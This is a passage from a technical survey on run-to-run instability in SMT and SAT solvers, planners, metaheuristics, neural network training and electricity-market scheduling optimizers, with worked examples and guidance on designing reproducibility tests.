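The trouble is that Z3 can reach the same term in different ways. Suppose the limit is 3 and a query contains these statements:

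- f(0) is greater than 0
- f(3) is less than 0
- for every x, f(x + 1) is greater than f(x)

The third statement gives f(1) at depth 1, f(2) at depth 2 and f(3) at depth 3, which is enough to find the contradiction. Another statement might lead from f(0) straight to f(2) but count as three steps because using it takes a lot of computation. If Z3 applies this one first, it records f(2) at depth 3. The step from f(2) to f(3) would then have depth 4, so Z3 skips it and returns "unknown". The new method, included in Z3 from version 5.0, lowers the recorded depth when Z3 finds a shorter route.

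Cebeci and colleagues tested the change on 55 queries that had been unstable in Mariposa, with 100 versions of each. The number of "unknown" results fell from 489 to 29, and the number of queries for which the solver proved some versions and returned "unknown" on others fell from 27 to 4. Timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779. The conjecture looks strong for queries on which the solver gives up early, since one repair removed 94% of those failures. It remains open for timeouts, which were already the more common failure. Some timeouts may have fixable causes that nobody has found, while others may come from queries that are hard to solve.

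Other remedies change the query before it reaches the solver, for example by pruning irrelevant statements or putting the rest into a standard form. *Sundance* (2026), which introduces a small SMT solver for program verification, concludes that no existing technique fully solves the problem. It proposes that using a solver with few heuristics would make the sources of instability easier to control.

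### Time limits and measures of instability

Cebeci and colleagues also criticise measures that depend on a time limit. If the limit is too short, ordinary variation in solving time can make a stable query look unstable. If it is too long, a query may count as stable even though some variants take far longer than a developer would tolerate. Mariposa labelled five of their 11 queries unsolvable. Every variant of three of these queries reached the 60-second limit, but Z3 solved them in less than a second after the bug fixes.

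They would prefer a measure closer to what users notice, such as whether solving times fall into separate fast and slow groups. They also want a single explicit seed to control every arbitrary choice in a solver. In one case, a query succeeded with every seed, but failed with every seed after Dafny changed the names in it. Z3 used the names to order its choices, so changing the seed could not reveal the problem.

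Evans and colleagues measured the spread of solving times by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, as Koch and colleagues did for MIP solvers. They called a query unstable if they were 95% confident that this ratio was at least 1. When some variants timed out, they used the success rate instead. They made 60,000 variants by shuffling the assertions of queries from three sources, and ran Z3 and cvc5 on them with a 20-minute limit.

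Instability was most common among hard queries from a tool that checks whether a program can reach an error state. Z3 was unstable on 29% of these, compared with 8% of randomly chosen queries from the same tool. The figures for cvc5 were 9% and 6%. Z3 was unstable on at most 1% of queries from a different kind of program analysis, even among those classed as hard. An overseer therefore can't assume that a percentage measured for one solver or application holds for another.

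They also found that queries with longer average times tended to have a larger relative spread. That analysis includes only queries for which every variant finished, so it omits those that came closest to the limit or exceeded it. The method reduces the problem with time limits but can't remove it, because nobody knows how long an unfinished run would have taken.

Competitions could give developers a reason to improve stability. Shah and colleagues propose a separate instability track for SMT-COMP, the annual contest for SMT solvers, with Mariposa as the test. One possible score is the number of stable queries minus the number of unstable ones. Suppose solver A is stable on 900 queries and unstable on 80, while solver B is stable on 860 and unstable on 10. A has more stable queries, but B has the higher score, 850 to 820. Another possible score is the total solving time for stable queries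 plus twice the time limit for each of the other queries. Shah and colleagues also suggest counting quick "unknown" results separately from timeouts, which would help show whether a repair like the one in Z3 5.0 has worked.

### Planners and the order of actions

A planner's input lists the possible actions, each with its conditions and effects, along with a starting situation and a goal. The order of the actions does not change the problem, but a planner may use it to decide which of several equally promising actions to try first.

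Howe and Dahlman (2002), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, showed that the order in which actions are listed can considerably affect a planner's performance. In *On the Effective Configuration of Planning Domain Models* (2015), Vallati and co-authors described an automated method that rearranges the actions and the facts they refer to in order to improve performance. In tests with six planners on seven types of problem, the order had a "remarkable impact" on performance. The method must first learn from many example problems, so it suits an operator who solves the same kind of problem repeatedly.

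These effects complicate any comparison between planners, a main concern of a later article by the same group, *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration* (2021). If a test uses only one description of each problem, a planner may win partly because of the arbitrary order in which that description lists its elements. A fairer test would run every planner on several orders.

Some planners translate their problem into a query for an SMT solver, and so inherit that solver's sensitivity. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) reports an experiment that divided the query's constraints into four groups and reordered the groups. Running times varied by more than 25%, but the time needed to prove that no plan existed was not sensitive to the order. This finding about proofs may hold only for similar encodings, since Mariposa's results show that verification queries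 can behave quite differently.

Vallati and Maratea, in *On the Configuration of SAT Formulae*, applied the same idea to SAT solvers. Their program learns how to order clauses and literals using simple features, such as the length of a clause or how often a variable appears. They tested three solvers on six sets of formulas with a five-minute limit. Total timeouts fell from 486 to 471 for CaDiCaL, from 380 to 362 for Glucose, and from 503 to 486 for Lingeling.

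The improvements are only 3 to 5%, but that is enough to affect a close contest. Lingeling timed out on exactly as many reordered formulas as CaDiCaL did on the original files. The best order also differed between solvers and between types of formula, so a contest organiser could not choose one order that was best for every solver.

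## Measuring sensitivity in metaheuristics and neural network training

Reordering an exact solver's input mainly affects its running time. With a metaheuristic, which usually stops after a set number of steps, a new seed or a tiny change to the input can lead to a different and possibly worse answer. Neural network training, which also searches without proving its result optimal, shows similar effects.

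### Starting points, ties and random moves

Hill climbing is one of the simplest of these methods. The program starts from one candidate answer and looks at its neighbours, the answers that one small change would produce. It moves to the best neighbour and stops when no neighbour is better. Suppose nine candidates stand in a row, and a greater height means a better answer:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
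| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 9 |

A climber that breaks ties to the left starts at position 5. Both neighbours have a height of 5, so it moves left to position 4, then to position 3, and stops at a height of 7. Raising the height at position 6 from 5 to 5.001 removes the tie, so the climber goes right and stops at a height of 12. A change of 0.001 in the input changes the final height by 5, even though each run is exactly repeatable.

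The result also depends on the starting point. In the original row, a climber that starts anywhere from position 1 to 5 ends at a value of 7, and one that starts further right ends at 12. A single random start therefore misses the top five times in nine, while five independent random starts all miss it only about 5% of the time. If a climber takes the first improvement it finds instead of the best one, the order in which it checks its neighbours can also change the result. From position 5, such a climber ends at 7 if it checks left first and at 12 if it checks right first.

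Simulated annealing can escape from the lower peak because it sometimes accepts a worse answer. Under the usual rule, the program accepts a drop of size d with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the run. Getting from position 3 back to position 5 requires accepting two drops of 2. The probability of accepting both is about 14% at T = 2 but only 0.03% at T = 0.5. The seed determines which moves the program tries and which drops it accepts, and so whether it crosses the valley in time.

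Evolutionary algorithms make random choices at more stages. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) lists the starting population, the choice of parents and the choice of mutations. It compares several algorithms using 20 seeds for each.

### Poor answers that look finished

The climber that stops at 7 has neighbours of 4 and 5, and the one that stops at 12 has neighbours of 8 and 9. Both stop because neither neighbour is better, and nothing in the first run shows that it went badly. An exact solver that stops early reports an optimality gap, which limits how much better the optimum could be. Most metaheuristics have no such bound, so a bad run can finish on time and return a valid answer with no sign that it is poor.

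Comparing several runs helps, but agreement between them is weak evidence. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a better answer, ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time.

Disagreement between repeated runs can be a sign that the result is wrong. Biologists use heuristic search to find the family tree that best explains a set of gene sequences. *An investigation of irreproducibility in maximum likelihood phylogenetic inference* reports the results of running two popular programs, IQ-TREE and RAxML-NG, twice each on 19,414 sets of sequences with identical parameter settings. The shape of the tree differed between the two runs in 18.11% of cases for IQ-TREE and 9.34% for RAxML-NG. In simulations, the trees that changed between runs were more likely to be wrong.

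*Computational Reproducibility of Molecular Phylogenies* treats this as a natural consequence of heuristic search and not a substantial problem. In its tests, the programs consistently found trees that scored higher than the true tree, so a more thorough search would not necessarily have come closer to the truth. It sensibly recommends combining trees from several seeds into a consensus. Still, good scores are little help to someone who needs the tree itself. When researchers in the earlier study combined the gene trees from each run into species trees, the species trees differed between runs in 9 of 15 datasets.

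### Experiments with seeds and problem instances

Average quality is often fairly steady from one seed to the next. In *Exploring the fitness landscape of a realistic turbofan rotor blade optimization* (2019), engineers used the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES to adjust 30 parameters of a jet engine's fan blade in three runs that differed only in their seed. The runs improved at a similar rate, then diverged before reaching similar efficiency scores of 1.0397, 1.0391 and 1.0405.

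*M⋆* (2026) reports more variation in an evolutionary search that designs memory systems for language models. With five seeds on each of three benchmarks, the standard deviation was between 5.7% and 10% of the mean, and 14 of the 15 runs beat the strongest fixed competitor. The losing run was on the most variable benchmark, where the search averaged 0.421 and the competitor scored 0.373. That lead is only slightly more than one standard deviation, so one loss in five runs is not surprising.

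Repeating a search from the same starting point can understate how much its results vary. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes an evolutionary search, guided by a language model, that tries to solve 120 tasks. The number of tasks solved had a standard deviation of 0.19 across four repetitions from one saved initial draw, but 2.24 across three fresh draws. With a larger search budget, the standard deviation was 1.86 even when both the initial draw and the evolutionary seed were fixed, because the language model's provider did not return the same responses every time.

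Changing the problem instance is a separate test. BBOB, a popular set of test functions for optimizers, creates new instances of each function through transformations such as shifts and rotations. In *BBOB Instance Analysis* (2022), Long, Vermetten and colleagues examined 500 instances of each function and ran eight algorithms on them. The transformations seemed to preserve each function's general character, but Long and colleagues warn against ignoring the remaining differences, especially when each variable has fixed limits. One reason may be that a shift can move the best point closer to a limit.

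Rotating a map leaves the routing problem unchanged because the distances between cities stay the same. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) uses rotation to test four neural networks that plan routes. For each map, it measures how much longer the network's route is than the shortest one, as a percentage, at six angles and subtracts the smallest result from the largest. On one set of 20-city maps, the average difference ranged from 2.81 to 26.12 percentage points across the networks. On 100-city maps of the same type, it ranged from 0.81 to 4.81 points.

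### What "reproducible" means in evolutionary computation

Researchers in this field often call a result reproducible even when no two runs match. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of study by what the second team changes from the original study.

| Term | Code and data | Seeds and other random factors | Test problems and settings |
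| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatability | Original | Original | Original |
| Reproducibility | Original | New | Original |
| Replicability | New | New | Original |
| Generalisability | Original or new | New | New |

Bitwise reproducibility belongs in the first row. The second row covers whether a conclusion, such as "algorithm A beats algorithm B on these problems", holds with new seeds. An overseer who reads that an optimizer is "reproducible" should therefore ask which one the supplier means.

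López-Ibáñez and colleagues also distinguish random factors from fixed ones. Seeds are a random factor if the tester samples them at random, and the conclusions can then extend to other seeds. Test problems are often a fixed factor because the tester chooses them by hand, so the results directly support claims only about those problems. If a conclusion fails on new problems, the authors suggest returning to the original problems and settings, and then, if necessary, to the original code and seeds, to find where the difference arises.

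### Training as an optimization run

A neural network's output depends on its weights, which may number in the millions or billions. Training adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. Randomness comes from the starting weights, the order of the training examples and any random alterations to those examples. A developer who fixes all the random seeds and uses deterministic GPU routines can repeat a training run exactly.

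Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied one source of randomness at a time to measure its effect. In other runs, they changed only one starting weight, by the smallest amount the number format allows. Each row of the table covers 100 networks, and disagreement is the average share of test images that two of them classify differently.

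| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of training examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Rounding in GPU routines | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources of chance | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing a single bit had almost as much effect as all the sources of chance together. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the training data and by 10.42 points after three, yet both networks finished at about 90%. In linear models, which have no layers between input and output, changing a bit altered none of the test predictions. The effect was also weaker on MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, where disagreement was 0.30% after a one-bit change and 0.56% with all sources of chance.

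In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined when in training a small change matters. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, altered the copy slightly and trained both with identical random choices. They then blended the weights of the two finished networks in different proportions. If a blend has a much higher loss than the two networks, there is a "barrier" between them, which indicates that training has led them to different kinds of solution.

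Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier between the two networks. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large ones created any barrier. The distance between the two networks did not show the exponential growth that a simple model of chaos would predict.

Summers and Dinneen found a more gradual decline. When they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data, final accuracy varied nearly as much as when they introduced it at the start. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness on for the rest of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. Also, two networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual examples.

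Sensitivity does not always fade steadily during training. Kwok and colleagues found that more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable when later trained on a specific task. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found sensitive periods within pre-training itself. They trained a small language model for 5,000 steps and changed its weights by about 10⁻⁵ at different points. When they made the change at step 2,000 and trained for 200 more steps, the original and altered models disagreed on the most likely next token 35.7% of the time. Only 0.8% of their generated texts matched, although their losses on new text were almost the same.

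On 200 questions about everyday physics, the change at step 2,000 altered 28 answers but left accuracy at exactly 56%. Each question has two options, so 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the answers. With other seeds, the most sensitive of the tested steps was 1,500 or 3,500, so a developer can't find it from the training schedule alone. The effect was milder in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Small changes altered about 2% of its next-token predictions, but about a third of the generated texts still changed, because one different token can affect every token after it.

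### The dispute over whether the variation matters

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that much of the variation in test accuracy is harmless. A test set is only a sample, and a network may happen to suit the images in it without being any better on others. Across 60,000 training runs of a CIFAR-10 classifier, test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The quarter of the networks that scored best on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half.

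Jordan also estimated how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images. Let εᵢ be the share of networks that misclassify image i, and n the number of test images. If errors on different images are independent, they alone give test accuracy a variance of Σεᵢ(1 − εᵢ)/n². Subtracting this from the observed variance gives an estimate of the real differences in quality:

real variance = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − Σεᵢ(1 − εᵢ)/n²]

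If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Real differences between networks therefore had a standard deviation of just 0.033 points. These differences are this small only when networks train for long enough. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation of the real differences was 0.52 points.

All of this is consistent with the single-bit result, which Jordan reproduced. Multiplying one starting weight by 1.001 made pairs of networks disagree on 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for pairs trained with different seeds. The networks were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. A hospital that sorts thousands of scans may care mostly about average accuracy, but the seed may determine whether an individual patient's scan is classified correctly.

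Jordan found two exceptions even for average accuracy. The first was the language model BERT-Large, which had a real standard deviation of 2.08 points after training on a specific task, ten times that of the smaller BERT-Base. The second occurs when new inputs differ in kind from the training data. A classifier trained on photographs had a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches. An overseer may face this second situation whenever a system is used in a new setting.

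Networks with similar accuracy can also differ in other properties. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST with different seeds. For each of 100 images, they used a verifier to try to prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. The standard deviation across networks was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof, which averaged 54.3%. Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's reassurance extends to this kind of robustness.

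The contrast comes partly from their method. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. The verifier also had only five minutes per image and uses branch and bound, so some of the spread may come from its own search. Still, these explanations seem unlikely to account for the 83-point gap between the best and worst networks.

Training sometimes fails outright. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of a language model that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three reached 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their seeds failed when trained on data with added noise. With clean data, none of 20 seeds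 failed at any model size, though 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

### Designing the test

*Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, fixes 20 seeds in advance by starting at 17 and adding 73 each time, and allows no replacements after the results are seen. Each run then counts as one observation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against "pseudoreplication", or treating related measurements as independent. A network's answers to 10,000 test images reveal a lot about that network but are only one observation of the training process.

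The number of seeds depends on the spread between them and on the smallest difference that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two configurations, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

seeds for each, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) shows how much this can vary. In speech models trained with six seeds, detecting a difference of 0.5 in a fairness measure would take between 1 and 94 seeds, depending on the measure and the groups compared. Six seeds give only a rough estimate of σ, so these numbers are rough too.

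An operator may instead want to know how many restarts a metaheuristic needs. If one run finds an acceptable answer with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) runs. Ten successes in 100 test runs suggest that p is 10% and that 44 runs are enough, but the 95% confidence interval for p is 4.9% to 17.6%, so the number needed could be anywhere from 24 to 92. *A Statistical Analysis for Per-Instance Evaluation of Stochastic Optimizers* (Noori, Valiante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that keeps adding runs until the estimate is accurate enough.

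To separate the effect of the seed from that of the problem instance, the tester can run every seed on every instance. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses this design with 30 training seeds for agents that act in small grid worlds. With n_s seeds, n_m instances and one run of each combination, the variance of the average score is

σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_instance/n_m + σ²_combination/(n_s × n_m)

The last term covers seeds that do unusually well or badly on particular instances. Suppose the three standard deviations are 2, 4 and 2. With a hundred seeds on one instance, the average has a standard error of 4.0. Using ten seeds on each of ten instances reduces it to 1.4 for the same number of runs.

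The test instances should include equivalent variants, such as rotated maps or reordered lists, and versions with small real changes, such as a demand figure that is 0.1% higher. Keeping the seed fixed does not fully isolate the effect of reordering. If the generator picks items 3 and 7 for a swap, those positions hold different items after the list is reordered, so reordering may act much like a new seed. The tester should compare the spread of results across equivalent variants with the spread across seeds. If the results vary more across variants, the program is probably sensitive to something in the form of the input.

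As with a MIP solver, a report should give the median, the spread and the share of runs that failed. Here these should be based on answer quality, with the same number of steps or evaluations for every run. These figures alone would miss most of the changes in these experiments, so for a trained network the report should also state how often two runs disagree on the same input, including inputs unlike the training data. For a metaheuristic, it should include the answers as well as their scores.

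*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two language models that are each 60% accurate but whose predictions overlap on only 20% of examples. If the overlap means examples that both models get right, 20% is the minimum possible, because two sets that each cover 60% of the examples must share at least 20%. For metaheuristics, López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend saving every final solution, because errors in computing the scores can otherwise go unnoticed. Saved solutions also let the tester check whether two runs with the same score found the same plan.

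## Checking whether the answer changes, and not only the running time

An exact solver can prove its answer optimal in every run and still return decisions that differ from run to run. The running-time tests for MIP solvers would miss this because they do not record the decisions, such as which power stations to switch on or which crews to assign.

### Why a proof of optimality leaves room for different answers

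The proof of optimality covers only the best value, which several answers may share. If a schedule needs five of ten identical generators, there are 252 equally good ways to choose them, and the seed or the order of the input can determine which one the solver returns.

Solvers also report an answer as "optimal" once the gap falls below a set limit, often 0.01%. On a schedule that costs $8 million, this limit allows about $800 of avoidable cost, and many quite different schedules may cost at most $800 more than the best one.

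Numerical tolerances also leave a little room for the answer to change. A typical solver treats 0.00001 as zero for a yes-or-no variable. Suppose a constraint lets a factory make up to a million items if it is open and none if it is closed. With its "open" variable at 0.00001, the factory counts as closed but can still make ten items. A rounding difference may determine whether such a plan passes the solver's checks.

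A time limit can also change the answer, because the best plan found before the limit depends on the path the search takes. Reordering the file can therefore produce a different plan, even with a deterministic clock.

### A knapsack with two good answers

A knapsack holds 100 units of weight. Item A weighs 100 and is worth 101, while items B and C each weigh 50 and are worth 50. The best choice is A alone, but if A's value drops to 99, the best choice becomes B and C.

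| Value of A | Best total | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | 101 | A |
| 100 | 100 | A alone, or B and C |
| 99 | 100 | B and C |

The best total falls only from 101 to 100, but the new choice shares no items with the old one. A solver that accepts a gap of 1% could return either choice in each of the three rows, so changing only the seed might replace every item in the knapsack.

The total is stable here because it can't change by more than the largest change in any plan's value when the data changes but the constraints don't. If every possible plan's value changes by at most δ, the old best plan loses at most δ, so the new best total is at most δ lower. The same argument in reverse shows that it is at most δ higher. The choice of plan has no similar bound, because it switches completely as soon as another plan moves ahead.

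A small change to a constraint can greatly change the best total as well. If the knapsack holds 99 units instead of 100, neither A nor the pair fits, and the best total drops from 101 to 50.

An overseer usually cares more about the decision than the objective value, because people have to carry out the decision. The value is enough for some purposes, such as estimating next year's fuel budget. But even if a supplier shows that total cost varies by less than 1%, the crews assigned to each route may still change.

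### Almost equal costs and very different payments

Each day, grid operators decide which power stations to switch on and when, a problem known as unit commitment. When one utility owned every station, it had little reason to care which of two equally cheap schedules it used. In a market, each station's owner is paid separately, so some owners gain and others lose depending on which schedule is chosen. *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Oren, Svoboda and Johnson, 1997) showed that central scheduling can cause difficulties when stations have many owners that would not arise if they had only one.

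*Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Johnson, Oren and Svoboda, 1997) measured the effect on payments in a case study of 17 generators, using data from the Pacific Gas and Electric Company. Changes to the schedule that barely affected its total cost substantially changed what individual generators earned.

Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, repeated the study with real offers from 276 generators in New England. They first used Lagrangian relaxation, an older method that schedules each generator separately against trial prices and then repairs the combined result. By adjusting how quickly the method converged, they produced 11 schedules for the same day, which cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than the true optimum of $8.07 million.

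Depending on the schedule, 109 to 141 generators earned a different surplus (payment minus the costs stated in the generator's offer) than under the optimal schedule. One generator, which the optimal schedule left off, lost up to $13,716 in schedules that switched it on, because it ran too little to recover its start-up cost. Another had the same operating schedule as in the optimum most of the time, but made an average surplus of $479 instead of a loss of $2,387. It produced much of its power in an evening hour when the price was more than $45 per megawatt-hour too high. The most expensive generator needed in an hour can set the price for all generators, so one different choice can affect every payment.

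Even a solution very close to the optimum can produce different prices and treat individual generators differently. Sioshansi and colleagues ran CPLEX on the same problem until it proved an optimum, and examined the five suboptimal schedules it found first. The most expensive of these cost $398 more than the optimum, a gap of 0.005%, but its price for one hour was $114.95 instead of $59.72. Two generators had submitted identical offers. The optimal schedule treated them alike, but in each of the other five, one ran at a loss of $90.70 per megawatt-hour while the other stayed off.

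They then solved a fuller model of the New England market that maximized total surplus from trade. CPLEX found 38 schedules before reaching the optimum. The table shows six of them, with payments that include compensation for generators that would otherwise lose money.

| Schedule | Shortfall from the best total | Gap | Average change in generator surplus, per MWh | Largest price error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
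| 1 | $130,141 | 1.2% | $0.44 | 7.1% |
| 17 | $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 | 7.2% |
| 20 | $6,768 | 0.06% | $0.20 | 5.0% |
| 31 | $306 | 0.003% | $0.01 | 0.5% |
| 34 | $111 | 0.001% | $0.26 | 4.6% |
| 38 | $0.09 | 0.0000008% | $0.01 | 1.4% |

Schedule 34 is closer to optimal than schedule 31, but it changes the average generator's surplus far more. Even in schedule 38, which is nine cents short of the best total, a price is off by 1.4%. A smaller gap does not guarantee smaller errors in payments. Sioshansi and colleagues note that even reaching the exact optimum might not determine the payments, since there could be several optimal schedules.

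The compensation, known as a make-whole payment, covers any shortfall between a generator's revenue and the costs in its offer, so a generator that barely covers its costs breaks even whether or not the schedule includes it. These payments nearly eliminated the differences in surplus between CPLEX's schedules on the simpler problem, but they can't remove windfalls. Among the 11 older-style schedules, the largest change in one generator's surplus was usually either $26,950 or $23,556, whether or not the compensation was included.

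### What market operators do now

Solvers have improved greatly since 2008, but operators still stop them early. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2020) explains that US operators end the search when the schedule is provably within a set tolerance of the optimum or when time runs out. Most also make the compensation payments described above.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, recently tightened its solver tolerance after seeing the effects of a loose one. According to its *Tuning of Optimization Solver Configurations for SCED under RTC+B* (2026), a new market design added yes-or-no variables to the program that dispatches power stations in real time. Afterwards, in some intervals, the program did not assign certain stations their most profitable output, even though no constraint specific to those stations prevented it. In rare cases, it also priced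 congestion on power lines that still had spare capacity.

ERCOT and its software vendor ruled out a software error and traced the results to solver settings and possible weaknesses in the chosen algorithm. On 8 January 2026, ERCOT cut the accepted gap from 0.01% to 0.00001% and switched from an interior-point method to the simplex method. None of the known problems appeared in tests of the new settings, which is good evidence that the changes work for the cases tested. The New England results are still a reason to check payments as well as gaps. ERCOT was still investigating why the old algorithm had caused problems.

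Europe's day-ahead electricity market uses an algorithm called EUPHEMIA, which has a 12-minute time limit and may stop before it finds the optimum. It has an explicit rule for ties between identical block orders, which are offers to trade a fixed pattern of power over several periods. According to the power exchanges' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (PCR PXs, 2024), the order with the earlier timestamp has priority. If that doesn't settle the tie, the algorithm compares hashes computed from the orders' details. The exchanges call this "repeatable randomness" because it should favour no exchange but always gives the same result for the same orders.

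This rule makes some arbitrary choices fair and repeatable, though a bidder still can't easily predict how a tie between hashes will be resolved. It also covers only identical orders. Two valid sets of slightly different block orders can produce nearly the same total benefit but divide it quite differently. N-SIDE's *Maximizing Economic Welfare in Euphemia* (2026) explains that the main optimization maximizes the total without determining how buyers, sellers and the network share it.

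Operators can also reduce the effect on payments by changing how they calculate prices. The standard method fixes the on-off decisions in the chosen schedule and sets the price at the cost of supplying slightly more power. Eldridge and colleagues give an example with five identical generators, of which any four must run. All five possible schedules cost the same, but at the standard price of $25 per megawatt-hour, each generator that runs earns a profit of $250 and the idle one earns nothing. Calculating the price from a relaxation, in which generators can be partly on, lowers it to $15. No generator then makes a profit, whether or not it runs, so none loses by being left out.

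To compare pricing methods, Eldridge and colleagues add up the absolute changes in every generator's profit and in the consumers' surplus, relative to the best known schedule. They call the sum the payment redistribution. For prices from a relaxation that does not depend on the chosen schedule, they prove that

redistribution ≤ 2 × (schedule cost − lower bound) + 4 × (schedule cost − optimal value of the relaxation)

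Once the run ends, the operator knows every term on the right-hand side without needing to know the optimal schedule. A relaxation that closely matches the real problem makes the bound small. In tests based on PJM, a large US market, such a relaxation reduced the average redistribution from 0.80% of total cost to 0.01%. On a smaller test system, the redistribution fell from 10.1% to 0.12%.

Sioshansi and colleagues had expected payments to stay unstable under any solution method that stopped short of a full optimum. The later results show that much of the instability came from the pricing rule. By 2020 every US operator had adopted some form of alternative pricing for fast-starting generators, but that doesn't mean they had all solved the problem. The version used by MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, lets generators outside the schedule set prices only in narrow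 circumstances. Eldridge and colleagues liken it to a partial relaxation that raised redistribution to 25.1% on the smaller test system and for which they have no bound. Pricing rules also affect investment incentives and the size of compensation payments, and no method is best on every count.

### Nervous schedules and persistence

Outside electricity markets, people often notice the problem when they update a plan they have already published. *Optimization and Persistence* (Brown, Dell and Wood, 1997) describes a program that assigned 16 US Coast Guard cutters to weekly patrols, maintenance and training while minimizing travel time. In summer 1994, one cutter's three-week absence began three weeks late. Rerunning the program with only this delay produced 52 major changes to the schedule, each adding or removing a week of patrol. They affected 11 cutters and 12 of the quarter's 13 weeks.

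Brown and colleagues then capped travel time at the original 570 hours and changed the objective to staying as close as possible to the published schedule. The new plan needed only 11 major changes, five of them for the delayed cutter, and took about a third as long to compute. At least 41 of the original 52 changes had therefore been unnecessary, even with no increase in travel time.

They call this approach persistence. For yes-or-no decisions, it can use the Hamming distance, which counts the decisions that differ between two plans. If xᵢ is a decision in the new plan, then

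distance = (sum of xᵢ over decisions that were 0) + (sum of 1 − xᵢ over decisions that were 1)

The formula is linear, so a modeller can add it to a MIP as a constraint or as a penalty in the objective. Brown and colleagues used such a penalty in a program that assigned submarines to berths, because each move took time and interrupted services.

Managers at the food company Kellogg complained that their planning model was "nervous". When planners revised distant demand forecasts for a few products, the model rearranged production across months and factories. The remedy was to plan only five months at a time, fix the first month's plan, and then move the window forward. This stopped the model from reacting too early to distant, uncertain peaks in demand and made it quicker to solve.

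Persistence makes a new plan depend on the old one, so identical data can lead to different plans if the operators started from different schedules. For a replay test, the tester must save the previous plan along with the model and the seed. An operator should also occasionally compare the schedule's objective value with that of a plan made from scratch, because many small revisions can leave the schedule far from the optimum.

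### A theorem about nearby optimal answers

Persistence works well only if there is a good plan near the old one. Cook, Gerards and colleagues (1986), in *Sensitivity Theorems in Integer Linear Programming*, proved that one exists under certain conditions. They consider maximizing wx subject to Ax ≤ b, where all entries of A and x must be whole numbers. The limits in b then change to b′, while A and w stay the same.

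Suppose that both problems have a whole-number solution and that both LP relaxations have an optimal solution. For every optimal whole-number solution z of the original problem, there is then some optimal whole-number solution z′ of the changed problem for which

largest |zᵢ − z′ᵢ| ≤ nΔ × (largest |bⱼ − b′ⱼ| + 2)

Here n is the number of variables, and Δ is the largest absolute value of the determinant of any square submatrix of A.

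The proof goes from z to z′ in three steps. First, some optimal solution of the original relaxation lies within nΔ of z. Second, some optimal solution of the changed relaxation lies within nΔ times the largest change in b of that solution. Third, some optimal whole-number solution of the changed problem, z′, lies within nΔ of the second solution. The first and third steps each add nΔ, which accounts for the 2 in the formula, so the bound is never less than 2nΔ, however small the change.

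For example, a firm might send up to 1,000 parcels a day through two depots and earn €1 per parcel at either one, so every way of dividing 1,000 parcels between them is optimal. Here n is 2 and Δ is 1. If the limit rises to 1,001, the theorem's bound is 2 × 1 × (1 + 2) = 6, so there is a new optimal plan in which neither depot's total changes by more than six parcels. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the solver will return this plan. The solver could assign all 1,000 parcels to the northern depot one day and all 1,001 to the southern depot the next.

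The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the objective coefficients w. If a parcel earns €1 in the north and €0.999 in the south, all 1,000 go north, but raising the southern figure to €1.001 sends them all south. With a limit of a million parcels, the same change would move a million, although n and Δ would stay the same. No bound based on n and Δ alone could therefore cover such changes. Lowering A's value in the knapsack example also changes an objective coefficient.

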